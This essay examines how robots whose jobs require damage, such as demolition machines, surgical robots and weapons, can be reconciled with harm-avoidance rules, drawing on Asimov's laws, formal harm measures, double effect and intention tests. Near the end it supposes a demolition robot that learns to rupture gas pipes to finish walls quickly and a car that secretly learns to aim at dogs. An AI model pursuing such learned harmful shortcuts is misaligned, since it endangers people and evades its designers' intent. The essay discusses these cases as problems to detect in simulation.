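# Robots Whose Task Requires Harm: Reconciling Function with Safety Rules

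## Machines whose job is to do damage

Some robots do damage as part of their normal work. A demolition machine breaks walls, a surgical robot cuts living tissue, a weeding robot kills plants, and an armed drone destroys equipment and kills people. Engineers, regulators and the public also expect robots to follow general safety rules, most familiarly some version of "do no harm". A harm-avoidance rule is one that forbids or limits damage to people or things, whatever the task. Taken literally, such a rule would stop all these machines from working. Dropping the rule would not solve the problem, because a robot that is allowed to knock down a wall is still not allowed to injure the person standing behind it.

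The best-known harm-avoidance rule for robots comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in his 1942 short story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov wrote the laws to generate plots, most of which depend on the laws going wrong, but engineers and journalists still often cite them when discussing robot ethics.

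### Why the First Law fails for armed and surgical robots

P. W. Singer's op-ed for the Brookings Institution, *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009), gave three reasons for not applying the laws to real robots. The first is that they are fiction. The second is that nobody could build them into a machine. Singer quoted Rodney Brooks of iRobot, a company named after Asimov's book, who admitted, "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." The third, which Singer thought most important, is that people want some robots to do what the laws forbid. When people arm a Reaper drone with a Hellfire missile or mount a machine gun on a ground robot, harming people "is the very point". Singer argued that the other two laws also conflict with what armies want. An army does not want a robot that obeys any human who speaks to it, and it sends robots on dangerous missions because they are expendable.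 Much of the money for robotics research came from the military, so much of it paid for the opposite of what Asimov's laws require.

Singer's complaint about programming is much weaker than it was in 2009, because AI models now take instructions in plain English, though they may not apply them reliably. His main argument is as strong as before, because it doesn't depend on what engineers can build. A drone that followed the First Law would be useless as a weapon, and understanding the law better would make it refuse to harm people more reliably.

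Singer focused on the people behind the machines, asking what roboticists should agree to build and who should be allowed to use it. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) starts from the same observation, that military robots are explicitly meant to violate the laws, but proposes keeping the First Law and outlawing the robots that break it, with the treaty against chemical weapons as the model. If states accepted a ban, it would remove the conflict for weapons but not for surgical robots, which hardly anyone wants to get rid of.

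Surgery poses a different problem for the First Law because the law's two halves conflict. Cutting a patient open injures a human being, but leaving a burst appendix untreated allows one to come to harm through inaction. Asimov raises the problem in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), where a robot surgeon refuses an operation because it would injure the patient, and agrees only when the patient explains that he is also a robot. The operation is consistent with the First Law only because the law doesn't protect robots, so the story doesn't show how a robot could operate on a human.

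Elsewhere Asimov let his robots weigh one harm against another. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as design exercises and found that a robot often could not act at all without some risk to a human. A useful robot therefore has to judge how far it may breach the law. In one early story, the robot Robbie snatches a child out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. This reading allows surgery, but it replaces a flat prohibition with an instruction to do the least harm. To follow that instruction, a robot must rely on estimates of probability, which Clarke thought were mostly matters of judgment.

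Doctors have tried to save the First Law by applying it to the surgeon instead of the robot. Spillman and Sade (2014), in *I, Robotic Surgeon*, treat the robot as an instrument of the surgeon at the console, so the law becomes the physician's ordinary duty not to cause harm intentionally. Their concerns are about training: young surgeons who train on robotic hysterectomies may never properly learn the older techniques, and later patients could suffer for it. This approach is sensible for a machine that a surgeon steers, but it gives no guidance for one that plans its own cuts.

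It also doesn't explain the incision itself, which surgeons make on purpose. According to *Ethics in the operating room*, a 2024 review, surgeons harm the patient from the first incision, so "first, do no harm" does not meaningfully apply to them. *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, a 2026 paper, accepts that the duty to avoid harm is morally important but denies that it is an absolute rule, since physicians routinely accept a proportionate injury to prevent a worse one. Chemotherapy poisons the whole body, for example, and some treatments deliberately cut off a tissue's blood supply.

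### Harm as goal, means or by-product

The drone and the scalpel both break the First Law, but harm plays a different part in each job. Two questions sort most cases. The first is whether the machine would have failed at its job if the damage had not happened. A missile that leaves its target standing has failed, so the harm is the goal. A surgeon who could repair a hernia without opening the skin would still have succeeded, so the cut is not the goal. The second question is whether the plan relies on the damage. The surgeon's plan relies on the cut, which makes the cut a means. A demolition crew could bring down a wall just as well without raising dust, so the dust is a by-product that the crew foresees and accepts. Some by-products are certain, as dust is, and others are only risks, such as a brick falling on somebody.

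Most machines that do damage do more than one kind of it.

| Machine and job | Harm as the goal | Harm as a means | Accepted risk or by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolition robot removing a wall | The wall's destruction | Tearing out fittings to reach the wall | Dust, noise, falling debris |
| Surgical robot repairing a hernia | None | The incision | Bleeding, infection, a scar |
| Weeding robot clearing a field | Dead weeds | Usually none | Damaged crop plants |
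| Police robot stopping an attacker | None | Force against the attacker | Injured bystanders |
| Weapon striking a military target | The target's destruction, often with deaths | Breaching a wall to get at the target | Civilian casualties |

The sorting depends on where one draws the edge of the job. A farmer wants a harvest, and from the farmer's side dead weeds are only a means to it. The weeding robot's own job, though, ends with the dead weed, and it is simplest to go by the machine's job. (Whether removing a wall that its owner wants gone counts as "harm" at all depends on how one defines the word, which philosophers dispute.)

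A rule that ignores these differences can go badly wrong in policing. The First Law protects every human equally and gives a robot no way to tell a good person from a bad one. Clarke pointed out that a robot might therefore have to restrain an assault victim who is fighting back, to keep the attacker from being injured. He expected the same problem with prisoners, and thought it would limit how useful robots could be in prisons.

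Some proposed replacements for the First Law address the role of harm. The best known in Britain is a set of five rules that a group of researchers drafted in 2010 and that Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) later published in a journal as *Principles of robotics*. The rules address designers and users because, in the group's view, a robot is a tool and responsibility stays with people. The first rule tells designers not to make robots "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", with an exemption for national security. Tools have many uses, according to the commentary. Farmers shoot pests with guns, for example, and a knife can spread butter or stab someone. The rule therefore prohibits only designs whose main purpose is to harm people. A surgical robot is allowed because its purpose is not to injure, and an army's weapon is allowed under the exemption. The rule gives no further guidance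 once either machine is in use. The second rule asks people to design and operate robots within existing law as far as is practicable, and leaves the detail to that law.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, consider a different repair, rewording the First Law so that a robot may not *intend* to injure a human being. That would excuse most harm that is only a by-product and still forbid a machine from killing as its goal. The rule is harder to apply when harm is used as a means, since it is unclear whether a surgeon who intends the cut intends an injury. Génova and colleagues argue that the reworded law can't be programmed until someone settles what it would mean for a robot to have intentions.

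The artist and roboticist Alexander Reben deliberately built a machine that fits the table badly. It is a small arm on a platform, shaped rather like an excavator's, with a sterilised pin in place of the shovel. When it senses a hand, it runs an algorithm whose result Reben cannot predict, then either pricks the finger or leaves it alone. In KPBS's *A Robot That Harms* (2016), a reporter puts a finger under the arm and feels a tiny sting after it has swung past several times. Reben wanted people to argue about machines with power over human safety before such machines became common.

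In *The First Law*, his statement about the work, Reben distinguishes it from weapons. A land mine makes no decision because it always goes off when someone steps on it, and a drone has a person in the loop. Both also serve a purpose, whereas most people regard "hurting and injuring for no purpose" as a moral wrong. Even if starting an argument counts as a purpose, the pinprick does nothing for the person who bleeds, and there is no task that would show which pricks are necessary. The lack of a task makes the robot a useful contrast. A surgeon's incision can be longer than the operation needs, and a demolition robot can take down more than the wall on the work order. The harm Reben's robot does can't be called excessive in this sense, because no task determines how much is needed.

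### Function, objective, constraint and side effect

Most discussion of these machines relies on four ordinary words, which can be explained with an example from *EPSRC principles of robotics* (Boddington, 2017), a commentary on the British rules. Dehydration is common among hospital patients, especially elderly ones, and trouble reaching and managing drinks sometimes makes it worse. Boddington imagines a robotic system that helps these patients.

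The system's **function** is what people designed and authorised it to do, which here is to help patients drink. This may differ from what it actually does. Its **objective** is the target its software actually works towards, perhaps a certain amount of water per patient per day. An objective is usually a simplified stand-in for the function, so achieving one does not always achieve the other. A **constraint** is a condition that every permitted plan must meet, however well the plan serves the objective, such as never scalding a patient or giving them too much water. A **side effect** is a change the machine causes that is not part of its goal. In Boddington's example, patients who drink more may wet the bed more. Staff may then fit catheters, some patients may become permanently incontinent, and others may fall on the way to the toilet at night.

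The drinks system could meet its objective every day, break none of its constraints, and still leave patients worse off. Boddington concludes that what counts as a safety problem depends on the task, and that people often describe the task too narrowly to anticipate the problem. For example, someone told only that there is a picnic on a sunny day may think swimwear and sunscreen are enough, when the picnic is a televised diplomatic reception in the White House Rose Garden.

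**Task damage** is the damage that a machine's function requires, whether that damage is the goal or a necessary step toward it, such as a surgeon's incision. A scar is a side effect even if it is unavoidable, because the operation does not need it. The designers of a demolition robot cannot adopt the rule "never break anything", because its job is to break things. The drinks system has no task damage, so its designers can adopt "never injure anyone" as a constraint without exceptions.

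### A wall and a fuel depot

Two invented cases show what they have to write instead. In the first, a contractor sends a demolition robot into a partly occupied building to remove one interior wall with a live gas pipe behind it. Breaking the wall is task damage and breaking the pipe is not, but the robot's hammer can reach both. A constraint against breaking anything would stop the robot at the first blow. An objective that measures only how much of the wall is gone, without constraints, would give the robot no reason to avoid the pipe. The work order probably mentions only the wall, but the contractor also wants the pipe and the neighbouring walls left intact, and dust and falling plaster kept away from the people in the other rooms.

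In the second case, an armed force sends a weapon to destroy a fuel depot, and civilians may be sheltering nearby. The goal is to destroy the depot, and any civilian deaths would be a by-product. The people who launch the weapon may not know whether civilians are there. This case is harder than the wall. A demolition robot that meets something unexpected can usually stop and wait for a person to look, while a missile in flight has very little time for that. A careful robot can also avoid damaging the pipe at all, but burning fuel may reach the shelter however accurately the weapon strikes. The choice may therefore be between accepting some risk to the civilians and calling off the attack.

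The stakes in the two cases differ greatly, but the designers in both must work out how to let a machine do the harm its task requires while holding it to every other safety rule.

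## What counts as harm, and when harm is intended

Whether the demolition robot harms anyone when it knocks down the wall depends on what "harm" means. On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account because it compares the person's situation with one that did not happen, called the **baseline**. A thief who takes $100 harms the victim, who would otherwise still have the money. A doctor who fails to save a dying patient does not harm them, because the patient would have died anyway.

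### Two drugs with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula that a computer can use. In its main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die of the disease. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction. Both drugs have an 80% survival rate, so an algorithm that looks only at survival would rank them equally. According to the paper, doctors systematically favour the mild drug.

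Their reason is that the harsh drug kills some patients who would have recovered untreated. Out of every 100 patients, 50 would recover untreated. The mild drug saves 30 of the other 50 and kills nobody. The harsh drug kills 20 patients, who are allergic to it. The example assumes that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would recover untreated, so 10 of those 20 would have lived without the drug.

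| Per 100 patients | No treatment | Mild drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | – | 0 | 10 |

The harm formula picks out the bottom row. For outcomes that one can list, it is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action the machine took, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U a number for how good the result is for the person affected. The baseline is the default action, ā, and y* is an outcome it might have produced. For each possible y*, the formula multiplies how much better off the person would have been by the probability of y*, given what actually happened. The "max" turns negative differences into zero, so gains in some cases cannot cancel losses in others. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm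 is 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the harsh one.

Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. For the mild drug that is 0.3 − 0, and for the harsh drug 0.4 − 0.1. A machine that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty:

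V = U − λh

The weight λ is the machine's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the machine is indifferent to harm, and at λ = 1 it needs two units of benefit to make up for one unit of harm. At λ = 1 the harsh drug scores 0.7 and the mild drug 0.8. For the two to score the same, the harsh drug would have to cause fewer allergic deaths, so that about 87 patients in 100 survived. In a model that Richens and colleagues took from trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the drug's effect by 2% and the expected harm by 90%.

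Richens and colleagues prove that any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes, and ignores what would have happened otherwise, will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if engineers retrain the system in the new environment. This includes an objective that simply gives deaths under the harsh drug a worse score.

The weak point is the data, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Trials of the harsh drug and the mild drug would both show 50% survival without the drug and 80% with it, which is consistent with anything from 0 to 20 harmed patients in 100. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) names this as the approach's main limitation, and *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) gets estimates or bounds only by adding assumptions.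 The difficulty is much smaller for a demolition robot. Walls and gas pipes rarely break on their own, so an engineer knows fairly well what would have happened if the robot had stayed switched off.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

The simple comparison fails when something else was about to cause the same loss. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a military drone near two camps that it cannot tell apart. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to massacre them. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. If it had held back, the rebels would have killed them all, so the refugees are no worse off than at the baseline. But hardly anyone would conclude that the drone did them no harm.

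Beckers and colleagues define harm by two conditions. The person must end up below a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the modeler chooses as the standard. Taking that action rather than some alternative must also have caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The rebels never attacked, so one asks what would have happened if the drone had held back and the rebels had still not attacked. The refugees would have lived, so the drone harmed them.

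A further condition identifies what Beckers and colleagues call *strict* harm. Suppose Bob's self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and he would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. The car has harmed Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved in time. If he is right, and the engineer adds "alert Bob" to the car's list of options, the same crash counts as a strict harm. So whether a harm is strict depends partly on which alternatives the engineer included.

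Richens and colleagues can also conclude that the drone harmed the refugees, by counting the bomb's direct effect and leaving out its effect on the rebels' plans. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose which effects count. Richens and colleagues answer with the example of a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if his officer swims out to him, and another will if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays and the soldier dies. The rule about holding facts fixed lets us suppose that the officer swims out and the first sharpshooter still doesn't fire, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. That seems wrong, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Neither definition handles every case well, and weapon designers can't dismiss these cases as far-fetched, because in a war several units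 may be ready to strike the same place.

### Choosing the baseline

Both definitions require someone to supply a standard of comparison, and that standard can change the verdict. Suppose a patient with the disease above dies untreated. If a bystander with no duty of care walked past, the natural default is to do nothing, so the bystander's harm is zero. If a doctor ignored guidelines that required the mild drug, the default is to give it. The patient would then have had a 60% chance of survival, so the doctor's harm is 0.6. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a waiter who gets no tip. They think the customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

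The choice of baseline can even remove the difference in harm between the drugs. Each drug fails 20 patients in 100, and 16 of those 20 would have survived on the other drug, so both have a harm of 0.16 when they are compared with each other instead of with no treatment. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the companion paper by Beckers and colleagues, proposes a measure that also counts the mild drug as harmful, because some patients it fails would have done better on the harsh one. Richens and colleagues object that people don't normally talk about medicines this way. They would call the mild drug less effective for those patients and keep "harmful" for a drug that leaves patients worse off than no treatment.

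Measuring harm against a baseline that changes causes a different problem. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example about latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the others stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six and leave the others with a less resistant infection. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. A hospital that kept switching to the less harmful option would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, which leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment.

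Sawant and Stensrud would drop the question of what would have happened to each patient and compare average utility, which cannot produce a circular ranking. But this comparison no longer distinguishes the mild drug from the harsh one, because their averages are equal. Keeping one baseline for every option sacrifices less and also prevents circular rankings, because the formula V = U − λh then gives each option a single score.

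### Consent and liability

If the baseline is the wall still standing, and the owner wants it gone, the demolition leaves the owner better off. The formula then gives zero harm and some benefit, so the robot does not need an exception to a rule against harming the owner.

This result depends on the owner's interest, not the owner's consent. An owner who signs for the wrong wall has consented and is still worse off. A vandal who smashes a wall that the owner secretly hated may do the owner no harm on this account, but had no right to touch it. Consent settles who may decide, so the comparison is still needed to tell whether anyone lost. The owner's agreement can seem like a complete answer because owners who consent to demolition usually don't lose by it, but it covers only the owner. A tenant who needed the wall, or a neighbour who breathes the dust, can be worse off whatever the owner signed.

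In surgery, consent mainly gives permission. The incision wounds the patient whether or not they agreed to it. If the operation succeeds, the patient is better off overall than without it, so the total harm is zero, although the cut is still a harm under the version of the formula that counts only direct effects. If the patient dies of an infection they would not otherwise have caught, the operation harmed them, but their consent remains valid. Most people would say a careful surgeon harmed this patient without wronging them.

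Enemy soldiers do not consent to being attacked. Philosophers of war instead call a combatant *liable* to attack, meaning that by taking part in the fighting the person has lost the usual right not to be attacked. They disagree about whether this applies to soldiers on both sides or only to those fighting for an unjust cause. On either view, liability differs from consent in two ways. A soldier can end liability by surrendering but not merely by objecting, whereas a patient can withdraw consent to surgery at any time by saying so. The attack is also for somebody else's benefit, whereas the surgeon operates for the patient's own good. Liability may mean that the attack was not wrong, but the soldier is still harmed, because death leaves them worse off than at any sensible baseline.

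A designer might try to remove the conflict by picking a definition under which the task does no harm. This is reasonable for the wall if nobody loses by it, but with people it can hide the harm, and the formulas make that easy. Richens and colleagues point out that any action is harmless compared with itself. If a weapon's maker chose "strike every depot on the list" as the default action, following the list would count as zero harm however many people died. A modeller using the definition by Beckers and colleagues could get a similar result by setting a group's default utility so low that even death does not fall below it.

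A machine has no reason to reduce a harm it has recorded as zero. A surgical robot that treated the agreed incision as harmless would have no reason to choose a shorter incision over a longer one. It is safer to record the injury as a harm and to record separately what permits it, such as consent or liability.

### The conditions of double effect

Suppose one strike on the fuel depot kills five people in a nearby shelter, and another strike kills five people intentionally. Both definitions of harm can give the two strikes the same total, but the doctrine of **double effect** treats them differently. It holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect even where causing the same harm intentionally would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence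 if the aim is to save one's own life and the force is no greater than necessary. In the usual modern illustration, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's morale and another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die, and many people condemn only the first.

Joseph Mangan's 1949 version has four conditions, and an action must meet all of them.

*The act must be good in itself, or at least morally neutral.* Knocking down a wall at the owner's request meets this condition. The attack on the depot meets it only if the depot is a legitimate target, which has to be settled on grounds other than double effect.

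*The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one.* The contractor meets this condition because they don't want dust or a broken pipe. The armed force meets it too, unless its commanders also hope that deaths in the shelter will frighten the town.

*The bad effect must not be the means to the good one.* The dust and any deaths in the shelter meet this condition because both are only by-products. A robot that broke the gas pipe to drive people out of its way would violate it, as would a plan to stop fuel deliveries by killing the civilian drivers, because in both cases the harm is the means.

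*There must be a proportionately grave reason for accepting the bad effect.* Removing the wall justifies an afternoon of dust but not a serious risk of a gas explosion, even though nobody intends an explosion. Whether the depot case meets this condition depends on how many people may be in the shelter and how much the loss of fuel would achieve.

The encyclopedia adds that any plausible version also requires the agent to keep the side effects as small as possible. It credits Michael Walzer with showing that this can mean accepting extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. The contractor would have to shut off the gas and clear the adjoining rooms. The armed force might have to use a smaller warhead or wait until the shelter is empty, and a weapon's software would need the goal of sparing civilians as well as that of hitting the target.

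The doctrine of double effect excuses harm only when it is a side effect, so it doesn't cover much of the damage these machines exist to do. A surgical incision, for example, is a means to an end. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s strict wording would rule out surgery, because it forbids using a bad means to a good end. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* rejects that reading, since surgeons may amputate a limb to save a life while regretting the loss. But the patient's consent and the benefit to the patient justify the amputation, and neither makes the injury a side effect. Killing an enemy soldier may be the goal of an attack, in which case any justification has to come from the soldier's liability to attack.

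*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", one that follows fixed moral rules. Under its fifth article, harm intended as a means or an end is impermissible, while harm foreseen as a side effect is potentially permissible. A surgical robot that followed this article literally could not operate, because an incision is harm intended as a means of treating the patient.

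### Double effect as a program

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a formal logic so that software can check actions against it. The software starts from a list of statements about a situation. Some describe how the world works, such as where a runaway trolley will be at each moment, and others describe what the agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Each effect also has a number, positive if good and negative if bad.

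The program then checks a proposed action in this order:

1. It looks for a proof that the action is forbidden. If it finds one, the action fails.
2. It adds up the value of everything the action would bring about or end, up to a chosen time limit. The total must be greater than a threshold, γ.
3. It checks the agent's intentions, which must include at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. It checks that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

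The informal version has one more condition, that the agent would rather not have been in the situation at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about hypothetical cases.

To determine whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still happens. If it doesn't, the harm was a means. The test cases were two well-known puzzles in which a trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill a third person. Without that person in the model, the diversion still saves the two, so it passes. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front of it. Without that person, the trolley does not stop, so the push fails. Each death counted as −1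 and γ was 0.5, so both actions passed the check on total value, and only the check on means distinguished them. The computations took seconds.

The wall and the depot pass the same check, as they should, because the wall still falls without the gas pipe in the model and the depot still burns without the people in the shelter. A hernia operation fails because the repair requires an incision. A weapon aimed at soldiers fails earlier, at the check on intentions. Both would pass only if someone scored the incision or the soldiers' deaths at zero or better, which again defines the harm away.

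Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their test for means becomes less intuitive when the harm and the goal involve the same objects, as they do in the depot case. The result there depends on how the engineer words the harm. If the harm is "the people in the shelter die", the strike passes the test. If it is "burning fuel reaches the shelter", the program deletes the fuel, no depot fire follows, and the strike fails. The 2017 program also could not handle uncertainty, which is a serious gap when nobody knows whether the shelter is occupied. A follow-up, *Strength Factors* (2017), works on adding uncertainty to the logic.

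### Would the machine choose the same plan without the harm?

The program can check intentions only if it has a list of them. One way to find out whether an agent intends a harm is to imagine that the harm does not follow and ask whether the agent would still choose the same plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from roughly this idea: an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. An engineer can run this test on a robot that plans with an explicit model. If the robot plans to strike a wall and this would break a gas pipe, the engineer can make the pipe unbreakable in the model and let the robot plan again. If it still plans to strike the wall in the same way, breaking the pipe was not one of its reasons.

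If an engineer tests whether a hernia patient's wound is intended by imagining the operation without the wound but with the repair still done, the wound will look unintended, because the cut was never the goal. To detect harm that serves as a means, the engineer has to include what follows from removing the wound: the surgeon cannot reach the hernia and so has no reason to operate.

The test also needs a correction for mixed motives. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, he would not plant the bomb if Rufus were safe but would still plant it if Sibella were, so the test correctly implies that he intended only Rufus's death. Now suppose he wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant the bomb if either one of them were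 safe, so by the simple test he intended neither death.

The corrected test uses the smallest set of outcomes that would leave Louis with no reason to plant the bomb if they were going to happen anyway. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both. The correction matters for weapons because software that gave credit both for a burning depot and for deaths nearby might choose the strike for either reason alone. Under the simple test, it would wrongly count as not intending the deaths.

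### The closeness objection

Even the corrected test depends on how people describe the harm. Jonathan Bennett noticed that the pilot who bombs civilians to break morale needs them only to seem dead until the war ends. He would still drop the bombs if they could be brought back to life afterwards, so by this test he did not intend their deaths. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the death is so close to what the pilot does intend that it seems absurd to separate them. Makers of robots could use the same excuse, saying that a police robot that shoots an attacker is meant only to "stop" him, or that a missile is meant only to "disable" a vehicle with its crew inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution to the problem of closeness has emerged.

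Warren Quinn instead asked whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and whether they are harmed as a result, even if the agent does not intend the harm itself. The pilot who bombs civilians to lower enemy morale does this however he describes the deaths, because he needs those civilians under the bombs, whereas the pilot who bombs a depot does not need anyone in the shelter. The deletion test of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord resembles Quinn's idea because it removes the people from the model and not just their deaths. This makes the test harder to evade by relabelling a death as something else, but the problem of shared objects remains.

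Quinn's version also treats more actions as suspect. Risky surgery is one, since the surgeon deliberately does something dangerous to the patient. Another is a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save his friends. Quinn thought such actions could be justified, but only by a greater benefit than the same harm would need as a side effect. A designer who uses his version therefore still needs rules about consent.

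Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. Many would say that this person intended the death, but would call the same death a side effect if the diversion saved five people. An engineer who approves of a strike may likewise be quick to call civilian deaths side effects. Some critics go further and argue that intention does little to justify harm in these cases. They think the justification comes from specific principles about when a given kind of harm is permissible, and that "double effect" is just a common name for the exceptions. That criticism seems strongest for the depot, where most of the practical disagreement would be about numbers, warnings and precautions.

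### Whether a machine can intend anything

All of this assumes that a machine has intentions, but Génova and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet define them. One answer is to consider only the intentions of the people involved, as Spillman and Sade did with surgeons. But when a machine chooses its own methods, the harm may come from a step that nobody asked for.

Another answer defines intention by how a system selects its actions, without assuming that it has a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a definition for AI systems, including language models, that researchers can test from behaviour. A system can intend an outcome only if its decision can influence that outcome and the outcome affects how well the system does by its own measure. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) adds that the system must have had a real choice, including some option less likely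 to produce the outcome. A missile that can no longer turn does not meet this condition, though it may have done so earlier.

Such definitions are easier to apply to some machines than to others. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that some older systems store their beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, so finding an intention is straightforward. Systems that learn by trial and error plan only implicitly. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought that their method could not verify a complete black box. One could ask it what it intends, but would then have to trust the answer. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, and from outside they look identical that day, even though one of them has learned to like killing dogs.

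Testing a system in many simulated situations can help show whether it intends harm, because a car that aims to kill dogs should sometimes swerve towards one when the road is clear. The same method could catch a demolition robot whose training rewarded speed and which learned to bring a wall down in a single blast by rupturing a gas pipe. If the robot ruptures the pipe whenever it contains gas but leaves an empty pipe alone, its plan relies on the explosion, even though neither the contractor nor the programmers intended one and one may doubt that the robot did. An engineer can discover this in simulation before the robot enters the building.

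## Why a rule against all harm stops the work

Suppose the contractor gives the demolition robot one rule that outranks all its other instructions: never harm anyone. The robot has an accurate map of the building and a steady arm, but it never strikes the wall, because any blow might break the gas pipe and a leak might kill a tenant. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. The argument behind it has four premises:

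1. Every useful action carries some chance of harming someone.
2. The rule outranks any benefit, however large.
3. The rule forbids a chance of harm, and not only certain harm.
4. Staying still harms nobody.

The first three premises rule out every useful action, and the fourth leaves staying still as the only thing the robot may do.

### Rounding a small risk down to zero

The first premise is hard to deny because, as Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. If breaking a promise were absolutely wrong, for example, any action might be wrong, because it might break a promise the person made years ago and forgot. Similarly, a robot in a seemingly empty building can't be certain that nobody has slipped in.

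In practice, software lists a limited number of things that can go wrong and ignores the rest. People do the same. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that nobody can keep every uncertainty in mind, so an engineer designing a product questions a few parts at a time and takes the others for granted. How much we may ignore depends on the stakes. Someone who has just checked a revolver will say they know it is empty, but may still object if another person points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger. Rounding small risks down to zero lets the robot act, but an engineer has then decided how small is small enough, so the supposedly absolute rule contains an unstated probability limit.

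Rejecting the third premise, which looks easier, could leave a rule that almost never applies. The rule would cover only harm that is certain, and almost nothing is certain. A robot that was 99% sure of breaking the pipe could go ahead if the job were valuable enough.

One could also forbid only intended harm, following the doctrine of double effect. The demolition robot could then start work, since it doesn't plan to break the pipe. This doesn't help with a weapon that aims at people. Huemer asks how sure an attacker must be that the person they mean to harm is not innocent. Requiring complete certainty would forbid every attack, so an attacker who may ever act still needs a probability limit.

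### Stopping can be dangerous too

The "through inaction" clause in Asimov's First Law removes the fourth premise, because a wall left standing might fall on a tenant. But an absolute rule with this clause forbids both acting and staying still, so the robot has no permitted option. To choose, the robot would have to compare the risks of acting and not acting, as Clarke found that Asimov's robots did.

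Even without Asimov's clause, staying still can count as doing harm. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss Jonathan Bennett's example of an earthquake that throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the person on top moves. Lying still would count as harming the other person, not merely letting them die. Similarly, cutting power to a demolition robot that is holding up a concrete slab would drop the slab. Switching off will not always be safest, so the robot's designers have to work out the safest state for each stage of the job.

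### Strict priority, a harm budget and a weight

A robot that compares risks still needs some way to rank safety against the task. Suppose it has four plans for a day's work on the wall, with these invented figures:

| Plan | Share of wall removed | Chance of breaking the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wall alone | 0% | 0% |
| Light blows everywhere | 60% | 0.2% |
| Light blows near the pipe, heavy blows elsewhere | 90% | 0.6% |
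| Heavy blows everywhere | 100% | 4% |

Call the share of the wall that plan *a* removes R(a) and the chance of a broken pipe C(a). *Strict priority* compares the plans on safety first and looks at the task only to break ties:

maximise R(a) among the plans with the lowest C(a)

The robot leaves the wall alone, even if the risk from light blows is only one in a billion. A rule against irreversible changes would also stop the robot, because breaking a wall is irreversible. One advantage of strict priority over a flat ban is that it always gives an answer. If the wall were cracked and had a 3% chance of collapsing onto the pipe by itself, light blows would be the safest plan and the robot would start work.

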